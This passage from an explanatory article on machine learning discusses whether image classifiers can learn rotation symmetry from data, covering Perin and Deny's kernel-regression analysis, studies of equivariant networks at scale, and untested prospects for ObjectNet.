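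Their explanation uses a known result about extremely wide networks, which behave like a method called kernel regression. It predicts the label of a new picture from the labels of the training pictures, giving weight to each according to a fixed measure of similarity. Perin and Deny consider two classes, labelled +1 and −1, whose rotated pictures alternate around a ring. If one picture is missing, the error in predicting its label is

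$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle \lambda^{-1}\rangle}.$$

The $\lambda$ values describe how similarity varies around the ring, from slowly changing patterns to the fastest, $\lambda_N$, in which similarity alternates between classes. The denominator is the average of the inverses of all the $\lambda$ values. An error above 1 means the picture is put in the wrong class.

With only two rotations per class, the sum can be worked out by hand. Let $a$ be the similarity between neighbours on the ring, which belong to different classes, and $b$ the similarity between the two rotations of one digit. The four values are $1+2a+b$, $1-b$ (twice) and $1-2a+b$, and the last is $\lambda_N$.

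| Similarity to the other class, $a$ | Similarity to the same digit rotated, $b$ | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | Wrong |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.46 | Right |

The network succeeds when the missing picture resembles other pictures of its own class more than those of the other class. Adding angles helps because it supplies closer neighbours. Nothing in the formula lets the network learn how rotation changes one digit and apply that to another. Perin and Deny conclude that ordinary networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't built into them. This fits the finding that robustness to pose spreads mainly between similar classes.

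The theory covers infinitely wide networks whose measure of similarity stays fixed during training, whereas in real networks it changes. Perin and Deny's experiments with ordinary networks matched the formula, but they used only digits and don't rule out that networks trained on larger and richer data could learn a symmetry. One type of convolutional network, which averages its features over the whole picture before classifying it, also had much lower errors on rotated digits than the others, for reasons the theory doesn't fully explain.

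### The case for more data instead

Perin and Deny's results are compatible with the view that data is enough. Accuracy on the missing pose rose steadily with the number of angles, so a network that sees enough of them doesn't need the general rule. But this takes more data, and the amount needed grows quickly when rotation combines with changes in size, position and lighting. Cohen and Welling also cite earlier work showing that AlexNet, after training on ImageNet, had learned features that change in a roughly predictable way under rotation, though nobody had designed it to.

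Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared the approaches directly on predicting how solid objects move when they collide. A transformer with built-in 3D symmetry needed less data than an ordinary one, but training the ordinary one on rotated and shifted copies for enough passes through the data removed this advantage. The makers of well-known models for protein folding and for the shapes of molecules had already dropped built-in symmetry because they saw no benefit from it.

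When Brehmer and colleagues compared the networks by computing power instead, the equivariant transformer had the lower error at every level they tried, over a thousandfold range. But they counted theoretical operations, and training times for the same count differed by up to ten times, partly because their equivariant software used the hardware less efficiently. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage grows with scale when networks predict the forces between atoms.

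Both studies give the network full 3D positions, for which rotational symmetry is exact. Neither is good evidence about photographs, where nobody can build the most important kind of rotation into the network. The case for relying on data instead is stronger for ObjectNet than for physics, because the best ObjectNet scores rose from 29% to 88% without any component designed for rotation.

### No results on ObjectNet yet

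Nobody seems to have shown that group convolution or canonicalisation raises accuracy on ObjectNet. Cohen and Welling's paper came out three years before the dataset. Mondal and colleagues tested on CIFAR, COCO and the small STL10 dataset. Singhal and colleagues tested on datasets including ImageNet, Objaverse and CO3D.

At the speeds Singhal and colleagues report, FoCAL could try eight rotations of all 18,574 overlap photographs in about two and a half hours on one graphics card, and generated viewpoints in about three days. Borji's box crops would suit it better than whole photographs, because rotating a whole photograph to set a kettle upright also tilts the kitchen around it. The researchers would need to include a randomly chosen candidate as a comparison, because random views did so well on the hard frames. They would also need to run the same procedure on ImageNet's pictures of those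 classes to measure how much accuracy it loses there.

Rotating the picture can help only when the camera already sees a familiar side of the object, which by the earlier estimate happens in at most about half of all orientations. In the other orientations, such as an iron photographed from below, any gain would have to come from the views that TRELLIS generates.
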